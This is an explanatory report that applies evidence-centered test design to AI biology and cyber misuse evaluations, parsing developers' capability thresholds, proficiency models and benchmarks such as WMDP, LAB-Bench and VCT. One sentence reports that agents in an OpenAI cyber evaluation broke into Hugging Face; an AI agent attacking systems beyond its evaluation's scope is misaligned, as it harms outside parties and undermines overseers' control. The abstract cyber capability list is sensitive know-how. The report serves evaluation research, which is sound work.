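# Applying evidence-centered design to existing biology and cyber misuse evaluations

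## Evidence-centered design and what retrofitting it means

Evidence-centered design (ECD) is a method for making educational tests. The designer first decides what the test should allow someone to claim about a student, then works out what the student would have to do to support that claim, and finally writes the tasks. Robert Mislevy, Linda Steinberg and Russell Almond developed the method at Educational Testing Service, an American testing organisation, in the late 1990s. An analyst can also apply it to a finished test by asking what claims the scores could support. The tests that AI developers use to look for dangerous capabilities are natural candidates for this analysis.

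Several AI developers have published thresholds, which are written descriptions of capability levels that trigger safeguards when a language model or agent reaches them. In biology and cyber security, these thresholds describe operational capabilities, meaning the ability to cause harm under real conditions, such as by helping someone build a weapon or by attacking a defended network. A test produces a much narrower record, such as a selected multiple-choice answer or a string of characters retrieved from a practice computer. A developer may use such records to rule out a threshold (to show that a system has not reached it) or to rule it in. Both uses depend on a chain of reasoning from the record to the capability, and that reasoning may not be written down anywhere.

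Three kinds of evaluation supply most of these records. Of these, biology question sets are the cheapest to run. The evaluator gives the AI system a fixed list of questions, usually multiple-choice, about biological facts, laboratory work or interpreting data. Software scores the answers against a key and reports the percentage correct, often alongside human experts' scores.

Capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks come from security training and competitions. The organiser prepares a target, such as a web server with a known weakness, and hides a string, the flag, where only someone who has solved the exercise should find it. The AI system works on the target over many steps, typically through a command line, and software checks the string it submits. A flag is almost impossible to guess, unlike the answer to a four-option multiple-choice question, but a correct flag does not show how the system obtained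 it.

Uplift studies measure people's performance to estimate uplift, the difference an AI system makes to what people achieve compared with what the same people would achieve using other resources. A person can't attempt the same task for the first time both with and without the system, so researchers estimate the difference by randomly assigning participants to one condition or the other. The work may be a written plan or a harmless laboratory procedure. It provides much richer material than a multiple-choice answer, but recruiting participants takes time and money, and researchers must substitute a safe task for the dangerous one.

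### The layers and models of ECD

*On the Structure of Educational Assessments* (Mislevy, Steinberg and Almond, 2003) starts from the problem that testers see what students say, do or make in only a few particular circumstances, but want to know what those students can do more generally. Some of the connections between the two depend on theories about the subject and how people learn it, others on statistics, and others on the practical work of writing, delivering and scoring a test.

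ECD divides the work of making those connections into five layers, which *Evidence-Centered Assessment Design* (Mislevy and Riconscente, 2005) describes in detail. In domain analysis, designers find out what skilled people in the subject know, which tools and notations they use, and how to recognise good work. In domain modeling, they turn this into a plain-prose argument that connects the capabilities of interest to performances that would reveal them and situations that would elicit those performances. The conceptual assessment framework restates the argument as specifications. During implementation, people write the tasks, program the scoring and fit the statistical model to trial data. Delivery is running the test, from presenting tasks to reporting scores. The order is only a guide, since designers normally go back and forth between layers.

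Most of the vocabulary a retrofit needs comes from the conceptual assessment framework, which has three central models. The proficiency model, which Mislevy and his co-authors call the student model, lists the capabilities that the test makes claims about and describes how they relate. It can include a single overall ability or many separate ones, and a probability distribution over them represents the tester's current beliefs about one test-taker.

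The task model is the template for a family of tasks. It specifies the situation, materials, tools, limits and required output. It also determines the form of the work product, which is what the test-taker produces for scoring. *Implications of Evidence-Centered Design for Educational Testing* (Mislevy and Haertel, 2006) gives as examples a choice among alternatives, an essay and a sequence of steps in an investigation.

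The evidence model connects the other two. Its scoring rules turn work products into observables, which are scored features such as "correct" or "reached step 5". The same work product can yield different observables, depending on the claim. In Mislevy and Riconscente's example, a marker could score an essay about a chemical process for the flow of its paragraphs or for the accuracy of its chemistry. The evidence model also includes a measurement model, which is the statistical rule for updating belief about a proficiency from the observables. Adding up the item scores is an informal version of such a rule, and it suffices when the items give roughly independent evidence about the same proficiency. Reporting only a percentage on a question set therefore relies on a statistical assumption, even if nobody chose it deliberately.

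### The argument underneath

The models implement an argument whose structure ECD takes from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. *Argument Substance and Argument Structure in Educational Assessment* (Mislevy, 2003) illustrates this structure with a multiple-choice question. A student, Sue, correctly solves a logic puzzle about which parakeets share a cage. The claim is that Sue is good at analytical reasoning. The data are her correct answer and the logical structure of the puzzle. The warrant is the general reason why such data support such a claim, in this case that people who reason well analytically tend to do well on puzzles like this one. The backing is the evidence for the warrant, here a set of studies that found high correlations between scores on such puzzles and college grades, open-ended problem solving and employers' ratings of reasoning.

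Sue may also have guessed correctly. This is a rival explanation for her score, and further evidence can strengthen or weaken it. If she spent less than ten seconds on the puzzle, a guess becomes more likely. Toulmin's scheme also includes this further evidence, as "rebuttal".

The American law school admission test used puzzles about tasks such as sorting parakeets because students who could solve them tended to do better in law school, not because the puzzles resembled legal work. A multiple-choice answer can therefore be evidence of an ability that looks nothing like answering multiple-choice questions, provided someone has established the correlation. But these correlations come from people, who often learn about a task and how to do it through the same training. An AI system may have learned its answers differently, and the human correlation would then be weak support for a claim about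 it.

Mislevy divides rival explanations into two broad classes, taken from the validity theorist Samuel Messick. Scores can change for reasons unrelated to the capability ("construct-irrelevant variance"), or the tasks can cover too little of it ("construct underrepresentation"). An AI system scores low for the first reason if it refuses to answer or if its evaluators did little elicitation (the prompting, tools, training and effort used to draw out its best performance). Memorised answers raise the score instead. A developer mainly has to address explanations that make a score too low when arguing that a system is below a capability threshold, and explanations that make it too high when arguing that the system has reached it.

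### A worked example from network engineering

The Cisco Networking Academy teaches students to design, install and troubleshoot computer networks at an apprentice level. It long relied on hands-on exams run by its more than 10,000 local instructors, and the quality of the exams varied from site to site. In *On the Roles of External Knowledge Representations in Assessment Design*, Mislevy, Behrens and colleagues (2010) describe the web-based simulator the academy added to complement these exams.

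For the domain analysis, subject experts went through the course materials and identified the representations engineers use, including the network diagram, the command line and the control language of Cisco's devices. For the domain modeling, the designers drew on a general problem-solving pattern that fits aircraft repair and debugging as well as networks. In this pattern, a person faces a system in an unknown state. The possible states are finite, and each available test rules out some of them, but no single test is enough to identify the actual state. Much of the skill lies in choosing a next test that narrows the search.

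To support the claim that a student can find and repair a fault in a small network, the proficiency model needs a strategy component, the ability to plan and manage the search. It also needs knowledge of networks, which the design pattern lists as an additional requirement. A student who searches sensibly may still fail without that knowledge. The task model provides a written problem, a network diagram and a command line connected to simulated devices. Task writers can vary the complexity of the network, the amount of prompting, and whether the fault is simple, compound or intermittent.

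As the student types commands, the simulator saves two work products: the running configuration, which is a file with the final settings of each device, and a log of every command and every response from the network. In network configuration tasks, the scoring rules check the running configuration for three observables: the accuracy of the routing protocol, whether the access control lists (filters that permit or block traffic) are on the right devices, and whether the rules in those lists are correct.

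The log contains more evidence than the final configuration. One student may isolate a fault with a few well-chosen tests, while another may change settings more or less at random until the network recovers. Both can end with the same configuration, so only the log shows the difference. The log is also harder to score, because two competent students can type very different commands. Mislevy and colleagues report that an early prototype, NetPASS, used logical rules to identify key actions, the orderliness of the steps, and the number and seriousness of errors. Later researchers treated the log as a conversation between engineer and network and analysed it with statistical language processing, with promising results in placing learners on a scale from novice to expert.

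NetPASS also had a formal measurement model. Levy and Mislevy (2004), in *Specifying and refining a measurement model for a simulation-based assessment*, first asked experts how the proficiencies and the observables should relate. An expert might estimate how often a strong troubleshooter would get the top grade on a given observable. Levy and Mislevy used these judgments to set the starting probabilities, then revised those probabilities by Bayesian estimation with data from students.

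The warrant is that students who can troubleshoot a network will tend to leave a working configuration and an orderly log. Its backing includes studies of how experts and novices differ, and the simulator's similarity to real network devices. Students type the same control language into the same interface that engineers use to configure devices remotely, and the simulator returns the same messages. The designers also had to consider rival explanations for a student's result. A student who already knows the exam tasks could pass without troubleshooting anything, so the academy generated multiple versions of the exam. A student who is new to the simulator could fail because of the interface. The simulator covers the thinking involved in network work, but a good score is weak evidence that the student can install the physical equipment, which is one reason to keep the hands-on exams.

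### ECD for language benchmarks

*ECBD* (Liu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024), short for Evidence-Centered Benchmark Design, adapts the method to the benchmarks that researchers use to compare language models. It has five modules, a term chosen because "model" has another meaning in the field. For each module, the benchmark's creators must describe their choices, justify them, and support the justification with evidence. A worksheet of 20 questions guides the reader through the modules.

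The same worksheet also works for analysing existing benchmarks. Liu and colleagues filled it in for three: BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions from real users; SuperGLUE, which combines eight older datasets into a test of language understanding; and HELM, a much broader collection that had 15 datasets when its paper first appeared. One of the team filled in each worksheet using the benchmark's paper, and at least two others checked it.

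| ECBD module | Counterpart in ECD | Examples of what Liu and colleagues found missing |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Proficiency model | SuperGLUE includes "causal reasoning" without defining it or explaining its link to general language understanding |
| Content | Task model | HELM reuses BoolQ to measure social bias, among other things, with no argument that its questions elicit evidence of bias |
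| Adaptation | Presentation model, which covers how students receive a task | BoolQ and SuperGLUE do not specify how users should prompt or train the systems under test |
| Assembly | Assembly model, which covers how many tasks of which kind | HELM uses at most 1,000 items per dataset and does not describe how its creators selected them |
| Evidence | Evidence model | The creators mostly defend their scoring metrics as standard or as following earlier work |

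The three papers generally describe their design choices more often than they justify them, and they rarely offer evidence that the choices work. Their intended uses are also vague, and HELM leaves users to decide how to interpret its results. By contrast, a developer who runs a threshold evaluation has a definite use in mind, but the people who wrote the questions may have had a different one. In that case, the developer needs to justify the reuse, as HELM does with BoolQ.

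Liu and colleagues read only the papers, not the code or the websites. A missing justification also does not make a benchmark invalid, since somebody could supply it later. Still, their results are relevant to an anonymous reviewer's objection, reported by Mislevy and Haertel, that ECD may be just new words for what people already do. At least for these three benchmarks, filling in the worksheet exposed steps that the creators had not written down.

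### What a retrofit can and cannot recover

Retrofitting ECD means inferring the missing models from a finished test. This idea is close to the method's origins. Mislevy and Riconscente present ECD as a way to understand familiar tests as well as design new ones. Their running example is a graduate course in which students choose an existing assessment and work out its psychological basis, task design, scoring and measurement model.

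A retrofit can recover claims that nobody stated. For example, if the scoring key rewards only the final configuration, the test's claim is about results, even if its title refers to strategy. A retrofit can also recover the measurement model implied by a percentage score and show where a warrant is missing, which tells the analyst what evidence to look for elsewhere. These reconstructions need some caution because more than one design will usually fit the same tasks, and an analyst can easily write a more coherent argument than the test's makers had. It helps to record which parts come from documents and which the analyst inferred.

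A retrofit cannot recover evidence that the tasks never elicited. Mislevy and Riconscente note that well-defined problems give good evidence of how students carry out a procedure but miss how they would have framed the problem. Ill-defined problems reveal the framing, but a student who cannot get started leaves little evidence about procedure. An analyst who has only the scores from one kind of problem cannot extract the other kind's evidence from them. An analyst can recover evidence that the scoring ignored, but only if the evaluators saved it. For example, if Cisco had scored only configurations, someone could still go back and score strategy, provided Cisco had kept the logs. *Design and Discovery in Educational Assessment* contrasts structuring situations to evoke particular evidence with searching for patterns in the data at hand, and argues that practice gains from combining them.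 A retrofit has to rely on searching existing data, so it depends heavily on what the evaluators saved.

A small calculation, with invented numbers, makes the limit concrete. Let A be knowing about a procedure and B being able to carry it out. Suppose that 60% of test-takers with A also have B, that 10% of those without A have B, and that answers on the test depend on A alone. If *p* is the analyst's belief, after seeing the answers, that a test-taker has A, then the belief that the same test-taker has B is

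0.6*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*).

A perfect score on a very long test brings *p* close to 1 and the belief in B close to 0.6. More questions cannot raise that belief above 0.6, and a very low score cannot bring it below 0.1. Both limits come from the warrant, the assumed relation between A and B, and the test contains no information about whether that relation is right.

Tasks that need both capabilities at once have a different problem. Psychometricians can run into it when they fit a diagnostic model, which reports several skills separately, to a test designed to give one overall score. Fitting a model this way is what "retrofitting" usually means in their field. Suppose a test-taker with both A and B solves each task with probability 0.9, and everyone else with probability 0.2. A person with only A and a person with only B then have the same chance of producing any given set of results, so the results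 don't change the odds between them, however many tasks there are. An extra task that needs only A would help. With the same probabilities, success on it multiplies the odds in favour of the person with A by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. But adding that task requires a new round of testing.

In practice, then, a retrofit of a biology or cyber evaluation goes through these steps:

1. Restate the threshold as a proficiency model: which capabilities would an AI system, or a person with its help, need to have?
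2. Write out the task model of the existing evaluation, and list the work products that the evaluators kept.
3. Write out the evidence model, including the scoring rules and the measurement model, even if the latter is only a percentage.
4. For each step from observable to proficiency, state the warrant, its backing and the rival explanations. Mark each entry as documented, inferred or missing.
5. Calculate how far the scores should change belief about the proficiencies, separately for ruling out and ruling in.
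6. Where a link is weak, rescore saved work products, add tasks that elicit the missing evidence, or narrow the claim.
7. Compare the resulting argument with the decision that the developer actually took.

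## Turning a threshold into a proficiency model

A threshold is usually only a sentence or two in a company policy. To turn it into a proficiency model, an analyst has to work out who must have the capability, what they must be able to do with it, and whether they must be able to do all of these things or only some. The developer may have answered these questions while writing the threshold, but the published text does not always include the answers.

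### From threat model to threshold

In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) at Pattern Labs, an AI security company, describe how to set a threshold. Designers start with the decision that the evaluation has to inform, such as whether to release a system. They then do threat modelling, setting out who might use the system to cause harm and how. They make a threat model more specific by turning it into a risk scenario, with details such as the type of target and the time frame. They derive the critical capabilities from the scenario and set the level at which each becomes dangerous. They design the tasks only after setting these levels.

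In the running example, a decision-maker worries that software developers without security expertise could use an AI system to attack critical infrastructure. The decision-maker is concerned only with insiders, meaning developers who already work at the facility, which shortens the list of capabilities. Insiders can already program and know the infrastructure, so help with either would make little difference, and they don't need to research the target from outside. They do need lateral movement, which means getting from one computer on a network to other, more important ones. One possible threshold is therefore that the system can write malicious code that moves through the network and will probably evade standard security software.

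This work corresponds roughly to domain analysis and domain modeling in ECD. In a retrofit, the analyst often has only the threshold and the tasks, and must infer the scenario from them. The choice of scenario affects the list. For example, if the decision-maker had worried about outsiders, researching the target would have stayed on it.

### The current wording

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. A system that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development as well. OpenAI has been revising the framework since agents in one of its cyber evaluations broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI systems (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, August 2026). The wording below comes from version 2 of the framework.

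Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) has separate thresholds for non-novel and novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic labels them CB-1 and CB-2 in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new AI systems. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels.

| Threshold | What the AI system must be able to do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI High, biology | Give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats |
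| OpenAI Critical, biology | Enable an expert to develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a threat "without human intervention" |
| OpenAI High, cyber | Remove "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", including by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities |
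| OpenAI Critical, cyber | Develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal |
| Anthropic CB-1 | "Significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to "create/obtain and deploy" weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage |
| Anthropic CB-2 | "Functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing novel weapons with catastrophic potential |

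A zero-day exploit is a working attack on a software flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. A hardened system is one configured to resist attack.

Anthropic's footnotes make CB-2 much more precise. The team using the AI system might have millions of dollars and members with recent PhDs from leading programmes. Without the system, the team would have to recruit specialists, of whom there are perhaps hundreds worldwide. The weapon could cause harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse. The baseline is a world that has only the best AI systems of 2023. CB-1 is much less detailed, although Anthropic gives an undergraduate science or engineering degree as an example of a basic technical background.

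### Parsing the sentence into slots

An analyst can describe each threshold by specifying seven things: who acts, what help the AI system gives, which task, what outcome, under what conditions, compared with what, and how reliably. The examples below do this for two of OpenAI's thresholds.

| Slot | High, biology | Critical, cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Novices, meaning anyone with "a basic relevant technical background" | The AI system, equipped with tools |
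| Help from the AI system | "Meaningful" assistance; **empty** for its form, such as advice, planning or ordering supplies | Does not apply, since the system does the work |
| Task | Create known biological or chemical threats | Find flaws and build exploits, or plan and carry out an attack |
| Outcome | A threat exists; **empty** for its scale and for whether anyone has to use it | Working exploits for the first task; **empty** for what an attack must achieve |
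| Conditions | **Empty** for time, money, equipment and team size | No human intervention, or only a high-level goal; hardened systems; **empty** for time, computing budget and active defenders |
| Compared with what | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | **Empty**, though "novel" implies a comparison with known attacks |
| How reliably | **Empty** | **Empty** |

Neither threshold specifies how reliably people must succeed with the AI system's help, and this can change the result. For example, it is unclear whether one success among a hundred novices would be enough. OpenAI describes the associated risk as an increased "likelihood and frequency" of attacks, which suggests that a modest success rate could matter if many people try. But this is an inference from the text beside the threshold.

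When an analyst fills a slot from neighbouring text, the answer can also depend on which document they use. OpenAI repeats the Preparedness Framework's biology threshold word for word in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The governance framework covers incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. An attack that killed a few hundred people would meet the governance framework's definition but not the Preparedness Framework's.

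Small changes in wording can alter the conditions too. The Preparedness Framework applies its Critical cyber threshold to a "tool-augmented" system. OpenAI left that word out when it restated the threshold in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and again the following month in *Path to Astra* (2026). The later post also explains the threshold in everyday language. That version mentions tools again but replaces "without human intervention" with "without a person guiding each step". A system that an operator checks once a day and redirects when it gets stuck would meet the everyday version but arguably not the formal one.

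### Whose capability the threshold describes

Some thresholds concern what an AI system can do alone, and others concern what a person can do with its help. The Critical cyber threshold is the first kind, so its proficiency model describes the AI system. The system's performance still depends partly on the people who set it up. OpenAI says it tests with the best available scaffolds (software that lets a system run commands and work through many steps) and treats the result of any one round of elicitation as a lower bound.

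The High biology threshold is a claim about novices. An AI system might give excellent advice that a novice cannot follow, or mediocre advice that happens to fix the one problem the novice could not solve. The proficiency model therefore has to describe the person using the system, and it has to do so twice, because "counterfactual assistance" is a comparison. The uplift for one kind of person on one task is

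P(success with the AI system) − P(success with the comparison resources).

Suppose novices succeed 2% of the time with the tools of 2021, 6% with today's tools excluding a new AI system, and 10% with that system. The uplift is 8 percentage points against the 2021 tools and 4 points against today's. Experts might go from 60% to 62%, an uplift of 2 points. The AI system is the same in all three comparisons, but the uplift differs because it is a difference between two conditions and depends on the person, the task and the baseline. Uplift therefore can't be a trait of the system in the way that skill at finding software flaws can.

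OpenAI's fixed baseline keeps a system from dropping below High merely because competitors have released equally helpful ones. OpenAI deals with competitors in another part of the framework, where it allows itself to adjust safeguards under certain conditions. But a fixed baseline is hard to test against, since a researcher in 2026 cannot easily give a control group the tools of 2021. CB-1 has no stated baseline, so an analyst has to choose one.

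CB-2 involves a third condition. "Functionally substitute" means that a well-resourced team with the AI system could do what it would otherwise need a world-leading specialist to do. Suppose such a team succeeds 5% of the time alone, 15% with the AI system, and 50% with the specialist (these numbers are also invented). The system triples the team's chances, which is a large uplift, but it is far from replacing the specialist. This distinction explains how Anthropic could conclude, in its system card for Claude Mythos 5, that the system without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" but did not cross CB-2.

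Anthropic's threshold previously focused on assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record on a site that tracks changes to company documents. According to the record, Anthropic presents the new wording as a clarification. Anthropic (2026) writes in its version history that the revision serves "to better track the threat model of concern". Whatever the intention, the revision changes the proficiency model, because evidence that a system helps a team supports a claim about assistance, but a claim that the system can substitute for a specialist also requires an estimate of what the specialist would have contributed.

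### How the capabilities combine

Most harmful outcomes require several capabilities, and there may be more than one way to reach them. Suppose an analyst rates a test-taker on three capabilities using a five-point scale, where 3 is good enough, and the ratings are 5, 5 and 2. If the task requires all three, the test-taker falls short. If the weakest capability limits overall performance, the overall level is 2, which also falls short but shows by how much. If strength in one capability can substitute for weakness in another, the overall level is the average, 4, which is one point above the threshold.

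A percentage score on a mixed question set works like that average. If a developer asks about every stage of a biological attack and reports a single percentage, knowledge of one stage can make up for ignorance of another in the score, whether or not it would in a real attack.

The structure also determines how much evidence each conclusion needs. If every capability is necessary, a developer can rule out the threshold by showing that one is missing, but needs evidence on all of them to rule it in. If there are alternative routes, one complete route is enough to rule the threshold in, and the developer has to show that every route is incomplete to rule it out. For assistance thresholds, a missing capability may not be enough to rule out the threshold, because the person may supply what the AI system lacks. For example, a novice who can find a supplier through an ordinary search doesn't need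 an AI system that can help with buying equipment.

### A proficiency model for the biology threshold

OpenAI divides the creation of a biological threat into five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. These are a reasonable starting point, but they are parts of the work, and some capabilities are needed in several stages. The model below adds three such capabilities. Its short descriptions of the stages are based on the ordinary meanings of their names.

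| Capability of the novice with the AI system | Description | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Ideation | Settling on an overall plan | Documented stage |
| Acquisition | Obtaining materials and equipment | Documented stage |
| Magnification | Producing enough material | Documented stage |
| Formulation | Putting it into a usable form | Documented stage |
| Release | Using it to cause harm | Documented stage, but the threshold mentions only creating a threat |
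| Laboratory technique | Doing the physical work correctly | Inferred from OpenAI's reference to "assistance with laboratory work" |
| Troubleshooting | Working out why a step failed and correcting it | Documented in both OpenAI frameworks |
| Use of assistance | Asking useful questions, reporting results accurately, noticing bad advice | Inferred |

The first four stages are probably all necessary. Within a stage, laboratory technique and troubleshooting can partly substitute for each other, since a careful worker has fewer failures to diagnose, and a clumsy one who understands the failures can try again. The extent of this substitution depends on how much time and material the novice has, and the threshold doesn't specify either.

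A necessary capability may still contribute nothing to uplift. If novices could already manage a stage with the tools of 2021, a system that explains it perfectly does not move them closer to the threshold. Gekker and colleagues similarly advise evaluators to concentrate on bottlenecks, the hardest parts of the work, and capabilities that let an attacker operate on a much larger scale. For this threshold, the analyst would want evidence about where novices get stuck before deciding which of the eight entries to test most.

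Anthropic's CB-1 would give a slightly different model. It covers people who "create/obtain and deploy" a weapon, so the claim includes release, and obtaining a finished weapon is an alternative to making one. But in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic summarises CB-1 as the ability to help someone "synthesize a known weapon" and doesn't mention deployment. An evaluation that stopped at production would fit this summary but leave part of the policy's threshold untested.

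### A proficiency model for the cyber threshold

The Critical cyber threshold has two alternative conditions, and each needs its own set of capabilities. OpenAI's governance framework gives examples for this level, including the discovery and exploitation of unknown flaws, self-directed campaigns, and adaptation to defences. Combined with the stages that Gekker and colleagues discuss, they suggest eight capabilities:

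1. **Vulnerability discovery:** finding unknown flaws in hardened software.
2. **Exploit development:** turning a flaw into a working attack.
3. **Strategy:** devising a novel plan from a high-level goal.
4. **Reconnaissance:** learning about the target from outside.
5. **Initial access:** getting into the target's network.
6. **Lateral movement:** reaching the systems that matter within it.
7. **Adaptation to defences:** avoiding detection and changing approach when something blocks the attack.
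8. **Sustained operation:** keeping a long sequence of actions on course without human help.

The exploit condition requires the first two, across many different systems. The attack condition requires capabilities 3 to 8. In compressed form, with each number standing for a sufficient level of that capability, the threshold is

(1 and 2) or (3 and 4 and 5 and 6 and 7 and 8).

The attack condition can also be met in different ways. An attacker might gain initial access with a new exploit, with a known flaw that the target has not fixed, or by deceiving an employee. OpenAI's separate description of long-range autonomy gives some support for including deception, since it lists social engineering "when needed". Reconnaissance may also matter less if the goal comes with a detailed description of the target. This model is inferred, and a developer with access to its own threat models could improve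 it quickly.

The two conditions require different evidence. A system could meet the first by producing exploits on a test bench without ever operating inside a network. That would be weak evidence about the second, because the system would not have had to plan a campaign or deal with defenders. OpenAI's everyday explanation of the threshold in September described only the exploit condition. Meeting that condition is enough to reach the threshold, but a developer who wanted to rule the threshold out would need to test both.

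### Where the parsing fails

These thresholds don't define how much help is "significant" or "meaningful", or how many systems are "many". Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and the thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" without measurable conditions. Similarly, the blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with Anthropic that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, but wanted to know what higher test result would have triggered it.

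There are reasons to leave some of this open. Anthropic argues that AI is changing too quickly for it to specify in advance which evaluations will settle whether a system has passed a threshold. It acknowledges the drawback that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. Gekker and colleagues, by contrast, want a threshold to be reasonably easy to measure, to correspond closely to the threat, and to be clear enough that experts who see the results will agree on whether the system has exceeded it. They consider disagreement during the design phase much less harmful than disagreement after the results are in.

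A retrofit can show whether the missing standard matters, though it cannot supply one. For "meaningful assistance", an analyst could calculate the result twice, first assuming that doubling a novice's chance of success is enough, then assuming that it takes a tenfold increase. If the conclusion is the same both times, the vagueness matters little, but if it changes, the decision depends on a definition that the developer should state.

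It is more awkward when two different proficiency models fit the same text. OpenAI's High cyber threshold concerns a system that removes bottlenecks, "including by" automating operations. Since automation is only one way to meet the threshold, the sentence could describe either a system that attacks targets alone or one that makes human attackers much more productive. In the governance framework, OpenAI presents nearly the same sentence as a claim about "substantial capability uplift to small organizations". Testing that claim requires comparing small organisations with and without the system. A system could pass a test of autonomous capability by automating operations that such organisations already carry out easily with existing tools, but this would add little uplift. OpenAI says that the two frameworks together describe its practices, so the analyst cannot simply discard one reading.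 It is safer to write out both models and report the conclusion for each.

Some thresholds are defined by a test result, so they have no actor, task or harmful outcome to parse. For example, xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, has used an answer rate of less than 1 in 20 on restricted queries as a criterion. A system with expert knowledge of weapons would meet this criterion if it refused nearly every query, while a system that answered every query with nonsense would fail it. The answer rate is a useful observable about safeguards, but it doesn't measure what the system could do if someone got past them.

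OpenAI also sets numerical "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests, separate from the capability thresholds. Reaching an indicative threshold means that a system may have the capability, and OpenAI's safety advisers can then ask for further evidence. In the governance framework, OpenAI says that some evaluations can help rule out that a system has reached a capability threshold, even though passing them does not show that it has.

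## Recovering the design behind biology question sets

The proficiency model for OpenAI's High biology threshold describes a novice working with an AI system. Biology question sets test only the system, so the developer has to infer from its percentage score what a novice could do with its help.

Three sets are good subjects for a retrofit: the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP-Bio), the Language Agent Biology Benchmark (LAB-Bench), and the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) examined the practices of eight developers and found these three to be the most common publicly described benchmarks.

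### Three sets and their designs

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, wanted a public measure of hazardous knowledge, but publishing truly hazardous questions would be dangerous. They therefore wrote questions about knowledge that leads to, is closely related to, or forms part of hazardous knowledge. Academics and consultants first drew up a threat model running from planning an attack to releasing an agent, then wrote four-option questions for parts of it. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question. The paper lists 1,520 biology questions, but Ho and Berg count 1,273 in the version that developers use.

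WMDP is also meant for unlearning research, in which developers try to remove hazardous knowledge from a trained system without damaging its other abilities. A question is useful for this if the knowledge it tests would disappear along with the hazardous knowledge, even if no attacker would need to answer it. Ho and Berg suggest this may be why many of the questions resemble a science quiz.

Some documented evidence supports the use of proxies. Li and colleagues removed 122 biology questions that they considered too sensitive to publish and kept them as a private test. They tested two systems before and after unlearning, and each time the private score was similar to the public one. This supports using the public questions to infer more hazardous knowledge, although it rests on only four comparisons. It does not support inferring the ability to do laboratory work, because both tests are multiple-choice.

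LAB-Bench has the more constructive aim of measuring how useful AI systems are as research assistants. It covers searching the literature, reading figures and tables, using databases, working with DNA sequences, and troubleshooting protocols, according to *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), the paper on its successor. For ProtocolQA, the troubleshooting part, question writers plant an error in a working protocol, such as a wrong incubation temperature. The system receives the altered protocol and a question about it, and chooses from a list of answers. The prompt template, reproduced in *EMBL AI Librarian* (2026), a study of a life-sciences search tool for AI agents, always includes the option "Insufficient information to answer the question", so a system can abstain instead of guessing.

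SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, produces the VCT. Its 322 questions cover practical virology, especially troubleshooting experiments, and many include images. They exclude general molecular biology and overtly hazardous material. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk about SecureBio's work, Cai describes a typical question, in which the evaluator presents a laboratory scenario and asks which factors the researcher should change. The questions are multiple-response, so the system must select all the correct statements to get credit.

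| | WMDP-Bio | LAB-Bench (ProtocolQA) | VCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implied claim | The system has knowledge close to hazardous biological knowledge (documented) | The system can help a researcher find out why a procedure failed (documented) | The system can troubleshoot virology experiments as well as a specialist (partly inferred) |
| Task model | Short factual question with four options | Protocol with a planted error, a question about it, and lettered options | Laboratory scenario, often with an image, and several statements |
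| Work product | One letter | One letter, which may mean "insufficient information" | A set of selected statements |
| Scoring rule | Letter matches the key | Letter matches the key | Selection includes every correct statement |
| Missing warrant | From knowing separate facts to combining them in a long piece of work | From finding planted errors to finding accidental ones | From judging listed explanations to helping someone who has not yet identified the problem |

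The ProtocolQA warrant has a further weakness because, as Ho and Berg point out, a real attacker could look up the correct protocol. Carefully comparing the two documents would then reveal the planted error, just as the system does. The same comparison might not reveal an accidental error, because the worker may have copied the protocol perfectly and still have done something the protocol does not mention.

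### What a selected option records

Here is an invented question about baking. A student pours boiling water over sugar, immediately stirs in dried yeast, and sees no bubbles an hour later. What most likely went wrong?

- A. The sugar was brown instead of white.
- B. The hot water killed the yeast.
- C. The jar was too large.
- D. The yeast did not get enough light.

The work product is the letter B, and the observable is "correct". Neither records how the test-taker chose the answer. One person may know that yeast dies well below boiling point. Another may never have used yeast but see that the other options are silly, and a third may notice that only B refers to a detail in the question. An AI system may have seen the question and its answer in training.

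Choosing B also doesn't show that the student can carry out the next steps, which are to let a new batch of water cool, judge when it is cool enough, and decide whether the rest of the packet is still usable.

More importantly, the question writer has already done most of the troubleshooting by noticing the failure, mentioning the kettle, leaving out dozens of irrelevant details, and putting the true cause on a short list. A real student might tell an AI system only that the yeast isn't working. A good assistant would then ask how hot the water was, but a multiple-choice answer can't show whether the system would ask. The VCT can't show this either, because according to Cai it "only measures single-turn conversations".

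### How the format changes the evidence

Someone who knows nothing can expect to score 25% on four-option questions by guessing. If a test-taker knows a fraction *k* of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest, the expected score is

*k* + (1 − *k*)/4.

A score of 70% therefore corresponds to knowing 60% of the answers.

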